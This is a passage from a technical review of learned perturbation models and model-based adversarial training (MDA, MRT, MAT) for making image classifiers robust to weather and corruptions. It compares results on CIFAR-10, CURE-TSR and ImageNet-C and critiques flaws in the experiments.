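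That ratio rises quickly. For two one-dimensional Gaussians of unit width, with the prior centred at 0 and the encoder at 1, the prior's density is 33 times the encoder's at −3 and 665 times at −6. Without a cut-off there would be no finite bound. H is also the product of one such factor per latent coordinate. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it needs only one good code, which can be sought near the encoder's centre.

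Wong and Kolter consider part of the gap desirable, because a tight bound on the average would force every draw to resemble the same photograph. But with an exponential factor over hundreds of coordinates, Theorem 2 is more useful as a description of the training goal than as a number to rely on. Neither theorem limits how bad the worst image in the set can be, so a few codes may still decode to unrealistic pictures.

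### Choosing the radius

A small radius leaves out real conditions, and a large one lets in images that correspond to nothing real. Wong and Kolter choose ε from held-out pairs (x_i, x̃_i):

ε = max_i ‖ (μ(x_i, x̃_i) − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) ‖₂

For each held-out pair, the formula gives the distance, in the rescaled units, between the centre of the encoder's distribution and the prior's centre. The largest of these distances becomes the radius, so the ball contains the encoder's code for every held-out change. In the frog example the largest distance was 10.6, which Wong and Kolter rounded up to 11.

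Using the maximum as the radius ties the search range to observed data, unlike the fixed cube in which Robey and colleagues keep δ, but a single unusual pair can set the maximum. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions the radius was 28, although three quarters of the codes lay within 10.2. Wong and Kolter accept this because they consider a set that is too large the safer mistake when preparing for an attacker. That is less clear for weather, because a search for high loss will favour the outer region, where the generator had the fewest examples to learn from.

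Distance from the centre also depends on the type of corruption. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out the snow, frost and fog. Results at small radii therefore apply to blur and compression, even though the generator also learned weather.

### Image corruptions on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and cats. Wong and Kolter used 12 scripted corruptions at the highest severity: snow, frost, fog, four kinds of blur, changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Applying each to the 50,000 training images gave 600,000 pairs, and one CVAE learned all 12 corruptions.

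Robey and colleagues then trained classifiers of the same design in different ways. One learned directly from the scripted corruptions. Another learned from images that G made with random δ, a method they call model-based data augmentation (MDA). For a third, a seven-step gradient search found a high-loss δ for each image, a method they call model-based adversarial training (MAT). The table gives accuracy in percent. The unseen corruptions, which were not in the training data, are Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The last three columns give robust accuracy after a 50-step search within the stated radius.

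| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Scripted corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| MDA | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| MAT | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| Norm-bounded, ℓ₂ | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
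| Norm-bounded, ℓ∞ | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Training with random sampling gave 90.5% accuracy on ordinary corrupted images and training with the search gave 90.3%, a difference that another training run could easily reverse. The search helped only when the test changes were also chosen by a search, raising robust accuracy at ε = 10.2 from 43.4% to 55.6%.

That gain needs careful interpretation because the test searched the same generator that had supplied the training images. If G draws fog badly, both training and testing use the bad fog, and the score doesn't measure performance on fog that G cannot draw. The columns for corrupted and unseen images avoid this problem because their images come from the original scripts. In those columns, the search made almost no difference. The largest test radius also leaves out a quarter of the real codes, probably including some that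 represent weather.

More surprisingly, both methods beat training on the scripted corruptions themselves, by almost three points on corrupted images and about four on clean ones. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for the scripted-corruption baseline and reused it for the other two methods, so the tuning did not favour the generator. One likely reason for the gain is that the scripts supplied only the highest severity, while G also produces mixtures and intermediate forms.

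Wong and Kolter point out that lower scores are expected for AugMix and the norm-bounded methods, which had no access to the 12 corruptions during training. Their AugMix classifier also did worse than the published one, a known problem with the released code.

These experiments show that a CVAE can learn corruptions, but not that one is needed, because scripts generated all the pairs and so already modeled the variation. The learned model adds a continuous δ that a gradient search can optimize.

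### Lighting in real rooms

The lighting experiment uses real photographs from *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (2019). Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues photographed 1,016 indoor scenes under 25 lightings each. They mounted a flash on motors and aimed it mostly at walls and ceilings, so that reflected light reached the scene from different sides. Crowd workers then labeled the material in each part of the picture.

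Because none of the 25 lightings is the "clean" one, Wong and Kolter trained their CVAE on random pairs from the same scene. The task was material segmentation, which is labelling every pixel as wood, fabric, metal or another material. They tested on 30 scenes not used in training. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly, first under the real lighting changes and then after a search within a radius that covers 50%, 75% or 100% of the validation codes.

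| Training | Real lighting changes | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| All real lightings | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| MDA | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| MAT | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

At the full radius, MAT reached 35.4%, against 27.1% for training on the real lighting photographs. On real lighting changes, however, MAT scored 41.7% and training on the photographs scored 45.2%. The search does not explain MAT's lower score there, because MDA, which uses the same generator without a search, scored 41.5%. Something about the generated images made them less useful for training than the photographs. Wong and Kolter did not report results for a model trained on both, though that would be the obvious choice for anyone who already has the photographs.

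As with CIFAR-10, the robust scores are measured on images from the generator used in training, and they depend heavily on the radius. At a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the validation codes, MAT beats training on the real photographs by only 1.4 points. Most of its advantage appears near the edge of the ball, where dark shadows begin to hide objects in the worst-case images. If a shadow completely hides a wooden table, a model can get "wood" right only by guessing from the surroundings. This is a milder form of the problem with a large pixel budget, which allows an image to become a grey square.

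With only 30 test scenes, a difference of a point or two could also depend on which rooms were in the test.

### What pairs cost and what they control

Murmann and colleagues needed about five minutes and 78 exposures per scene, or roughly 85 hours for the whole collection, not counting travel and labelling. They could work this fast because they could change the direction of the flash while the furniture stayed still. They also switched off the room lights, closed the blinds and scaled every image to the same brightness on a grey reference sphere. The 25 versions of each scene therefore differ in the direction and softness of the light, but hardly in its amount. A generator trained on them has little basis for rendering dusk or night. The images were also all taken inside 12 buildings, so none of them show streets.

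If a fixed camera photographed one street in many kinds of weather, the cars and pedestrians would also change between pictures, and the CVAE would learn those changes as part of the weather.

Paired images, where available, give the collector control that MUNIT lacks. The collector determines which changes δ can represent by choosing what differs between the photographs in each pair. The mix of classes doesn't need to match across conditions, and training the generator doesn't require image labels.

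Wong and Kolter found that a clear reference image helps too. Their CVAE reconstructed corrupted CIFAR-10 images from the encoder's codes with an error of 0.005 when x was always the uncorrupted image, and 0.019 when x could itself be a corrupted version.

Training may not require many versions of each image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the approximation error was 0.10 with one rotated, shifted and rescaled copy per digit and 0.11 with an unlimited supply. Those changes are simple and the training set had 59,000 digits, so street photographs may well need more versions of each image. Wong and Kolter did not train an unpaired generator on the same images, so it is unclear how much the pairs improve accuracy.

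### Later uses of the idea

The most direct follow-up, *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), joined a CVAE and a classifier into one network with δ as its input. A verification program then tried to prove that the network gives the right label for every δ within a given radius. The program encloses the network's curved functions between straight lines, which makes the proof easier but can produce false counterexamples. When that happens, the program tightens the lines near the false counterexample and tries again.

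For CIFAR-10 fog, the program verified 84 of 100 correctly classified images at a radius of 0.1, but only 11 at 0.5. The program had 20 minutes per image and could run out of time, so the unverified images were not necessarily misclassified. On MNIST digits with a learned slant, the program verified 86.6% of images at a radius of 0.1 for a classifier trained with MDA, compared with 62.4% for one with ordinary training. The classifiers were much smaller than common image models, and each proof covers only the images that the CVAE can make. Wu and colleagues suggest that people inspect the counterexamples to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

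Other papers pursue the same aim but get the perturbation set from a different source. *GSmooth* (2022) fits a neural network to scripted transformations such as zoom blur and pixelation, then uses that network to certify classifiers against them. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) assumes access to an attacker instead of a generator, and derives bounds on how many successful attacks a learner needs to become robust. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns a distribution of perturbations for a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of fixing one in advance. The learned distribution puts much of its weight away from the centre, towards the edges where the classifier is more likely to change its prediction.

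## Searching the generator for the hardest condition during training

Classifier training can begin once a variation model has been learned from paired or unpaired photographs. Robey and colleagues proposed three training algorithms, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested two hybrids of them on snow and rain. All five algorithms share most of each training step and differ in how they choose δ.

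### One training step

The weights of G stay frozen from here on. At each step, the program takes a batch of labelled training images, usually 64, and chooses a δ in Δ for each one. G renders each image under the conditions that its δ sets, and the rendered image keeps the original's label. The program runs the classifier on the rendered images and on the originals, then adds up the losses:

L = Σ_j [ loss(G(x_j, δ_j), y_j; w) + λ · loss(x_j, y_j; w) ]

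Here j indexes the images in the batch, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean images count. Both groups used λ = 1, so the clean images counted fully. Finally, the program changes the classifier's weights w slightly to lower L.

The worst-case objective of Robey and colleagues has no term for clean images, so the second half of L adds one. Norm-bounded training needs this term less, because its perturbation set always contains the original image, at δ = 0. A snow generator made with MUNIT has no setting that leaves the image unchanged. Its decoder always produces a picture in the style of the snowy collection, and δ = 0 is the centre of the range of styles, probably something like average snow. With λ = 0, the classifier might never train on a clear image.

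Suppose the classifier recognises a stop sign in most kinds of generated snow but mistakes it for a yield sign when the snow is dense and the light is dim. Training on a rendering that it already labels correctly with high confidence changes its weights very little, so the program searches for harder renderings, such as the sign in dense, dim snow, which change them more. The hardest snow changes as the weights do, so the program searches again each time it returns to the image, which it does 100 times in these experiments.

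### Three algorithms and two hybrids

Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws δ at random and ignores the classifier:

```
MDA
for each image j:
    δ_j ← a random point in Δ
```

Model-based robust training (MRT) tries several random points and keeps the worst:

```
MRT
for each image j:
    draw k random points in Δ
    δ_j ← the point with the highest loss(G(x_j, δ), y_j; w)
```

Model-based adversarial training (MAT) climbs the loss step by step:

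```
MAT
for each image j:
    δ_j ← 0
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of loss(G(x_j, δ_j), y_j; w) with respect to δ_j
        δ_j ← the point in Δ nearest to δ_j + α·g
```

The gradient g points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and α sets the length of the step. The last line projects δ to keep it inside Δ. Suppose Δ is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the current δ is (0.9, −0.4), g is (0.5, −0.2) and α is 0.4. The step leads to (1.1, −0.48), which is outside the square, and the projection moves it back to (1, −0.48).

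The hybrids use the same loop as MAT with a different starting point:

```
MDAT: as MAT, but δ_j starts at a random point in Δ
MRAT: as MAT, but δ_j starts at the point that MRT chooses
```

Robey and colleagues use k in all three of their algorithms. It is the number of random draws in MRT (ten by default), gradient steps in MAT (ten) and rendered copies in MDA (three). Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write T for the number of gradient steps, and also used ten draws and ten steps.

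The three copies make MDA harder to compare with MRT and MAT. Robey and colleagues' program for MDA adds the losses of all the copies, so with λ = 1 the rendered images have three times the weight of the clean ones. MRT and MAT add one rendered image per clean image. If MDA does better or worse than MRT, the cause could be the lack of a search, the extra images or the different weighting. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues draw only one δ per image for MDA, which removes the difference in the number of rendered images.

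In the published pseudocode for MAT, the step length is proportional to the gradient, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right. An image that is easy to classify at δ = 0 will therefore hardly change in ten steps, even if a much harder condition exists elsewhere in Δ. In norm-bounded training, programmers often use only the sign of each entry of the gradient, which keeps the step length fixed. The same method would work in MAT.

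### Why the search is only approximate

Robey and colleagues describe the training problem as "nonconvex-nonconcave". For a fixed image and fixed weights, the loss as a function of δ can have many peaks, because it passes through two neural networks, and no efficient general method finds the highest one. The loss as a function of w is just as irregular. So the program takes a few steps changing δ to raise the loss, then one step changing w to lower it.

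If δ is very short, one could try every combination of values on a grid. With a spacing of 0.1 between −1 and 1, each coordinate has 21 values. Two coordinates require 441 renderings per image, which takes a lot of computation but is possible, while eight require about 38 billion.

A weak search also makes the training loss harder to interpret. The loss at the δ it finds is at most the true maximum over Δ, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low value may mean that the classifier handles every condition in Δ or that the search keeps missing the conditions that cause errors, and these two cases look the same in the training log.

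MAT has a further requirement. To climb the loss, the program has to know how a small change in δ would change the loss, and by the chain rule that is

∇_δ loss = Jᵀ · ∇_x′ loss(x′, y; w), with x′ = G(x, δ)

The second factor measures how much the loss changes when each pixel value of the rendered image changes. J contains the derivatives of G, which measure how much each pixel value changes when each coordinate of δ changes. For a 32 by 32 colour image and a δ of eight numbers, J has 3,072 rows and 8 columns. A program can compute the product without constructing J by using backpropagation, the standard way of tracing a loss back through a network.

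Gradient search over δ works if G is differentiable. A neural network normally is, and so is the fog formula in which the visibility V serves as δ. JPEG compression with a whole-number quality setting is not, because its output changes in jumps. An effect in a commercial video editor may be smooth, but the training program cannot compute gradients through software that returns only a finished picture. MDA and MRT use only the pictures G produces, so they work in all these cases. One could also estimate the gradient by changing one coordinate of δ at a time and rendering again. With eight coordinates, that takes nine renderings per step, or 90 for ten steps, and drawing 90 random points may be a better use of the generator.

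### A worked example

An invented example with a single number δ shows how each method can fail. Let δ lie between −1 and 1. Let the classifier choose between two labels, and let its margin, the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, be

m(δ) = 1 − δ − 1.5δ² + 3δ³

The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), the cross-entropy for two labels. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

| δ | Margin | Loss | What happens there |
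|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.50 | 2.58 | The true worst case |
| −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 | Below this δ, the classifier is wrong |
| −0.21 | 1.12 | 0.28 | The bottom of a valley in the loss |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | MAT starts here |
| 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | A local peak in the loss |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.20 | The easiest condition |

At δ = 0 the loss rises as δ increases, so MAT increases δ. With α = 0.5, δ goes through 0, 0.13, 0.32, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.54, where the slope is zero and the search stops. The loss there is 0.48, and the classifier still gives the right label a probability of 0.62. That probability is only 0.08 at δ = −1, but MAT cannot get there because it would first have to pass through the local minimum at δ = −0.21. MAT always starts at zero, so it would find the same local peak next time unless changes in the weights had altered the shape of the loss.

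The step size also matters. Both groups used steps of 0.01 for pixel noise. With α = 0.01, ten steps of MAT would move δ only to about 0.03 in this example.

The loss is higher than MAT's 0.48 wherever δ is below −0.58, which is 21% of the range. A single random draw therefore beats the gradient search with probability 0.21, and the best of ten beats it with probability 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or 0.91.

The usual way to improve the gradient search is to restart it from several points and keep the best result. If the steps are small enough, any start to the left of the valley leads to the true worst case. These starts make up 40% of the range, so MDAT, which uses one random start, succeeds 40% of the time. MRAT succeeds at least 91% of the time, because its gradient search starts on the correct slope and climbs to δ = −1 whenever one of its ten draws falls below −0.58. Ten full gradient searches from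 random points would succeed more than 99% of the time, but they take 100 gradient steps, while MRAT takes ten gradient steps and ten draws that need little compute.

These odds are much worse when δ has more coordinates. Suppose the bad region covers the same 21% of every axis, and δ must be in it on all axes at once. Suppose also that a gradient search finds the worst case only if it starts in the favourable 40% of every axis. The table gives each method's chance of success.

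| Search | One number | Two numbers | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 21% | 4.4% | 0.0004% |
| Best of ten random draws | 91% | 36% | 0.004% |
| Gradient search from one random start | 40% | 16% | 0.06% |
| Gradient search from ten random starts | 99% | 82% | 0.6% |

With eight numbers, a single draw has about a 4 in a million chance of landing in the bad region, so it takes about 180,000 draws to have an even chance of hitting it. The gradient search from a random start is about 160 times more likely to succeed than a single draw, but it still almost always fails.

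This is a pessimistic case. If only one of the eight coordinates made the sign hard to read, the bad region would again fill 21% of Δ, and ten draws would usually find it. The success of random sampling depends on the share of Δ that the bad region fills, whatever the number of coordinates. Anyone with a trained generator can estimate this share by rendering a few hundred images, each with a few thousand random values of δ, and recording the losses. If high losses turn up regularly, MRT with a modest k is enough. If they turn up once in several thousand draws, or only in a gradient search with restarts, random sampling will nearly always miss them.

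### Choosing the worst draw for each image or for the whole batch

The pseudocode for MRT given above selects the worst δ separately for each image, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe the method the same way. The pseudocode that Robey and colleagues published instead draws a separate random δ for each image in the batch and adds up the losses of the whole batch. It repeats this k times and keeps the set of draws with the highest total loss.

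For a batch of two images and two rounds of draws, the losses might be 3.0 and 0.2 in the first round and 0.5 and 2.0 in the second. The program keeps the first round because its total loss is higher, at 3.2 compared with 2.5. The first image gets its harder rendering, but the second gets the one with a loss of 0.2, even though the search found one with a loss of 2.0.

In a batch of 64 this happens all the time. A rough estimate, which is not in either paper, shows how much it weakens the search. Assume that, for each image, the loss over random values of δ is roughly normal with standard deviation s, and that the images are independent. The second assumption is reasonable because the program draws a separate δ for each image. The highest of k independent standard normal draws is on average c_k, which is 1.54 for k = 10. Choosing the highest-loss draw out of 10 for each image therefore raises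 the average loss by 1.54 s above that of a single random draw.

The total loss of a batch of m images has a standard deviation of s·√m. The best of k totals is on average c_k·s·√m above the mean, and dividing by m gives the gain per image:

gain = c_k · s / √m

For m = 64 and k = 10, the gain is 1.54 s / 8, or about 0.19 s. Choosing per batch therefore gives only an eighth of the gain from choosing per image, and MRT in this form is close to MDA with one draw per image. This may partly explain why the two methods often reach such similar accuracies.

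Raising k hardly makes up for choosing draws per batch instead of per image. Going from ten draws to 50 raises the gain from 0.19 s to 0.28 s and takes five times the computation. Choosing the better of two draws for each image gives 0.56 s, and the batch version would need more than 100,000 draws to match that. Smaller batches help a little. With ten draws, the batches of 32 that Robey and colleagues used for model-based training on ImageNet give a gain of 0.27 s.

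Real losses are not normally distributed. Most images in a well-trained batch have a loss near zero for almost any δ, and a few have losses that vary a lot. Those few, for which δ matters most, dominate the total, so the batch version works better for them than the simple formula suggests. If one image's loss varies four times as much as each of the other 63, that image gains 0.69 of its own standard deviation, still well short of 1.54, while each of the others gains 0.17.

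The released code may differ from the pseudocode, so it is unclear whether any of this affected the published results. The correction adds very little computation. The program keeps a list of 64 best losses instead of one total and updates each entry separately, with no additional renderings.

MAT avoids this problem, even though its pseudocode also sums the losses over the batch. As long as the classifier processes each image independently, the derivative of the sum with respect to δ_j depends only on image j, so every image still gets its own search. Comparing MAT with MRT as published would therefore measure the difference between a full search for each image and a very weak one, as well as the intended difference between gradients and sampling.

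### How large to make Δ

The search needs a limit on δ. Without one, maximizing the loss would move the search far from anything G was trained on. G may output noise there, and noise labeled "stop sign" gives a very high loss.

Robey and colleagues say that q, the number of coordinates in δ, should be small enough for the search to work but large enough for G to express the real variety of the condition. It should therefore grow with the complexity of both the condition and the images, so δ has two coordinates for small images such as those in SVHN and eight for GTSRB and ImageNet. In all the experiments, each coordinate ran from −1 to 1, so Δ was the cube [−1, 1]^q. They call this range "not fundamental" and say they plan to vary it.

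The range matters because the cube holds only about 5% of MUNIT's normal distribution of style codes when q = 8, compared with 47% when q = 2. In eight dimensions, a code drawn from the normal distribution typically lies about 2.8 from the centre. A code drawn uniformly from the cube typically lies about 1.6 from the centre, closer than 95% of the codes G received during its training. MDA and MRT therefore train mostly on a small central part of the variation the generator can produce.

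The corners of the cube are 2.8 from the centre, about as far as a typical draw from a normal distribution. MAT often pushes coordinates to their limits, so it can end up near a corner, where a random draw rarely lands. This greater distance, rather than the quality of the search, may explain part of any difference between MAT and the sampling methods, although greater distance does not necessarily mean heavier snow.

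An obvious alternative for MDA is to draw δ from the normal distribution itself. If G has learned its task well, its renderings then have the same mix of conditions as the real photographs in domain B. A uniform draw from a cube has no such justification. Robey and colleagues mention putting a distribution over δ in place of a bounded set, but leave this for later work.

For MRT and MAT, which do need a boundary, a larger cube is a poor solution. The cube [−2, 2]⁸ holds 69% of the normal distribution, up from 5%, but its corners are 5.7 from the centre. Only about one normal draw in 11,000 is that far out, and a search for high loss would move towards those corners. A ball with a radius of 3.9 is better because it holds 95% of the distribution without extending as far from the centre. Wong and Kolter use a ball for their paired generator and choose its radius from held-out pairs.

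One could also choose Δ without pairs, by using MUNIT's style encoder to turn a few hundred held-out real snowy photographs into style codes and taking a ball that contains most of the codes. Δ would then at least cover the conditions in most of those photographs, to the extent that the encoder describes them correctly.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues limit Δ with a severity setting ρ and train at two values, 2 and 5, which match the severity levels of CURE-TSR. With a MUNIT generator, one can make Δ milder or stronger by changing the range of δ or by training G on a domain B that contains only images of the chosen level. The second method is easier to interpret, because a shorter range of δ may mean less variety rather than less snow. The better severity setting depends on the weather at test time, and in their experiments it also differed between snow and rain.

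### What each method costs

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report how the compute each method needs per batch grows. It is constant for MDA, proportional to k for MRT, proportional to T for MAT and MDAT, and proportional to k + T for MRAT. When k = T = 10, MAT still takes more compute than MRT, although these growth rates make them look equal. MRT only has to run G forwards to generate images, while MAT also has to backpropagate through the classifier and G at every step to get the gradient.

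The next table counts these passes for one training image and one classifier update. The counts follow from the pseudocode, with a clean image in every update, assuming that MRT stores the rendering it selects and that MAT renders once more after its last step.

| Method | G forwards | G backwards | Classifier forwards | Classifier backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
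| Norm-bounded, ten steps | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| MDA, one draw | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MDA, three copies | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| MRT, k = 10 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| MAT, T = 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| MDAT, T = 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| MRAT, k = T = 10 | 21 | 10 | 22 | 12 |

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that MAT took the longest to train, followed by MRT, MDA, norm-bounded training and ordinary training. MDA took longer than norm-bounded training even though it makes only two forward and two backward passes through the classifier, compared with twelve of each. A single rendering must therefore have taken longer than ten forward and backward passes through the classifier. This is plausible because their classifier has only four layers and the generator is much larger. With a larger classifier on the same small images, norm-bounded training could easily become slower than MDA.

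The generator takes up most of the time, so speeding it up helps most. In a MUNIT generator, G(x, δ) = Dec_B(C_A(x), δ), and the content code C_A(x) does not depend on δ. The program can therefore encode each image once, run only the decoder for each new δ, and pass MAT's gradients back only through the decoder. Since G never changes, the program could also compute the content codes before training and store them. The codes for the 19,610 training images that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, at 16,384 values per code and four bytes per value. Storing the codes only works if the program does not crop or shift the images at random during training, because each altered image would have a different content code.

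MDA allows a bigger saving because its draws do not depend on the classifier, so one can make all the renderings in advance and reuse them for other classifiers. One rendering per image for each of 100 passes through those 19,610 images comes to nearly two million small pictures, or about 6 gigabytes uncompressed. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained every classifier five times with different random seeds, and all five runs could share such a set. MRT and MAT cannot use a fixed set in the same way, because the hardest δ depends on the current weights. A program could search a few stored pictures for the hardest one, but those pictures would be a very small sample of Δ.

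Memory can be a limit as well as time. Robey and colleagues ran their experiments on four NVIDIA RTX 5000 graphics cards, and on ImageNet they halved the batch size from 64 to 32 for the model-based methods because the cards had to hold several copies of each image. MAT also has to keep the intermediate results of G in memory until the backward pass finishes. This is manageable for a MUNIT decoder but a serious obstacle with diffusion models, which run a large network many times to make one image.

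All of this extra work happens during training. The finished classifier runs without the generator, so it takes the same time to label an image whichever method was used to train it.

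## Results on heavier weather, combined conditions and new datasets

The extra training time is worthwhile only if the classifier works in conditions it wasn't trained on. Robey and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which the severity of the weather, the classes of object, the combination of conditions or the whole dataset was new. They scored the classifiers on pictures from the datasets rather than pictures generated by G, so a classifier could not do well merely by learning G's version of snow. The classifiers for signs, digits and house numbers were small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The ImageNet classifier was ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

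### Heavier weather than the generator saw

Photographs of signs in light snow are easier to collect than photographs of signs in a blizzard. Robey and colleagues used CURE-TSR's severity levels to test whether training on milder conditions is enough to handle more severe ones. For each condition, they trained G without labels to turn level 0 images into level 2 images. They then trained a classifier with MRT, using ten draws and labelled images from level 0 only. The two baselines, ordinary training and norm-bounded training, used labelled images from both level 0 and level 2. None of the generators or classifiers was trained on levels 3, 4 or 5. The table gives accuracy in percent at those three levels; decolorization removes colour from the image.

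| Condition | Level | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| Snow | 4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Snow | 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 3 | 55.2 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| Haze | 4 | 54.0 | 63.1 | 79.1 |
| Haze | 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Decolorization | 3 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| Decolorization | 4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 89.6 |
| Decolorization | 5 | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
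| Rain | 3 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Rain | 4 | 71.7 | 66.4 | 78.7 |
| Rain | 5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

MRT scores highest in all twelve cases, although a few of its leads are small enough to be due to chance. With about 3,300 test images per level, chance could produce a difference of roughly two points. At level 5, MRT leads the better of the two baselines by 7.9 to 16.7 points, well beyond that margin.

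This is the strongest comparison in the paper because the baselines had more information than MRT. They had level 2 pictures with labels, while G had the same kind of pictures without labels. In the other three experiments, G gets pictures of the test condition and ordinary training doesn't, so a gain could come from the method or simply from those extra pictures. Here both MRT and the baselines used pictures of snow, and MRT still did better without the labels.

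The reason MRT helps at level 5 is less clear. G learned only from level 2 snow, so the classifier probably did not train on any blizzards. The likeliest explanation is variety, since G generates new snow each time a picture is used, while ordinary training reuses a fixed set of snowy pictures for 100 passes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers commonly fail on corrupted images because they memorise the fixed alterations seen in training. But G may also have produced snow heavier than level 2, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the search.

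In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports a second version of the experiment, in which every method gets the same labels. He trained G to turn level 0 into level 1 and gave all the classifiers labelled images from both levels. The next table compares the level 5 results of the two versions.

| Condition | Ordinary, labelled levels 0 and 2 | MRT, labelled level 0 | Ordinary, labelled levels 0 and 1 | MRT, labelled levels 0 and 1 |
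|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 68.4 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 70.1 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| Decolorization | 78.8 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 80.6 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 74.8 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

For snow and decolorization, ordinary training does worse when its labelled examples are milder, as one would expect, and MRT stays ahead by 10 to 16 points in both versions.

On the heaviest rain, ordinary training scored 80.4% after seeing level 1 rain but only 66.9% after seeing level 2, although training on heavier rain should not make a classifier worse there. Similarly, on level 3 haze, ordinary training scored 78.8% with the milder examples and 55.2% with the stronger ones. Something besides the severity of the examples must have differed, perhaps a training setting or a bad run. When both methods had the same labels, MRT led by only 1.2 points in heavy rain, so the 7.9-point gain in the first version is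 doubtful. The haze gain remains, but it is 9 points instead of 23.

The thesis also reports that MRT scored lower than ordinary training in mild conditions. On level 2 decolorization, MRT scored 85.0% and ordinary training scored 88.4%. On level 2 shadow, the scores were 88.7% and 90.3%.

### New classes of object on ImageNet-C

Next, Robey and colleagues tested whether a generator trained to add snow to one set of objects could add it to others. They trained G on ten ImageNet classes and the same ten classes in ImageNet-C, with a separate generator for each corruption. They then trained classifiers on 50 other ImageNet classes and tested them on those classes in ImageNet-C. These classes were new to G, but G had been trained on the same scripted effect that the test used.

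The classifiers used MDA with three rendered copies of each image. The table shows how often the classifier's first answer was right, followed by how often the right answer was among its first five.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 / 49.9 | 1.1 / 8.3 | 31.1 / 61.2 |
| Contrast | 41.1 / 73.4 | 0.7 / 6.8 | 50.0 / 79.5 |
| Brightness | 26.9 / 59.2 | 0.6 / 5.2 | 53.0 / 81.7 |
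| Fog | 8.7 / 29.5 | 29.1 / 57.8 | 24.6 / 50.8 |
| Frost | 16.3 / 39.0 | 29.5 / 58.4 | 36.0 / 67.2 |

MDA improves top-1 accuracy by between 8.9 and 26.1 points over ordinary training, but it is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the rendered weather. The model-based classifiers used batches of 32 images instead of 64 over the same 100 passes, so they made twice as many weight updates. Each update also used 96 rendered images on top of the 32 originals. Fifty ImageNet classes contain only about 60,000 training images, which is not many for a ResNet-50, so the additional training might have helped even without rendered snow. Accuracy on clean images would help to settle this, but the comparison does not include it. Robey and colleagues note that a ResNet-50 should reach more than 80% on the original test set, but that figure is for networks trained on the full dataset and does not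 tell us how well these 50-class classifiers did on uncorrupted images.

A more serious problem is that AugMix does worse than random guessing on snow, contrast and brightness. Guessing among 50 classes gives 2% accuracy for the first answer and 10% for the first five, and AugMix is below both figures on all three tests. Scoring this far below chance suggests an error in the experiment, such as different class numbering in training and testing.

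The other two rows make a failed run or a scoring error even more likely. AugMix does not use pictures of the test condition, so a single trained network can be tested on all five corruptions. A network is unlikely to label 29.1% of foggy pictures correctly but only 0.6% of brightened ones, especially when ordinary training gave much better results on brightness than on fog. Robey and colleagues accept the numbers and write that AugMix's accuracies "plummet" on some corruptions.

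AugMix's published results are very different from these. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. For one of these networks, they show improvement on every corruption at every severity. They also report better robustness on ImageNet-C, but they measure it as error relative to an older network, so those scores cannot be compared with the accuracies above.

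AugMix is at a disadvantage on this test because Hendrycks and colleagues left out edits that change brightness or contrast, to keep the benchmark's corruptions new to the classifier. That could reduce its gain on brightness, but it cannot push accuracy below chance. Robey and colleagues ran the released AugMix code with its default settings. That code has a known problem, but the classifier that Wong and Kolter trained with it still did slightly better on corrupted images than an ordinarily trained one.

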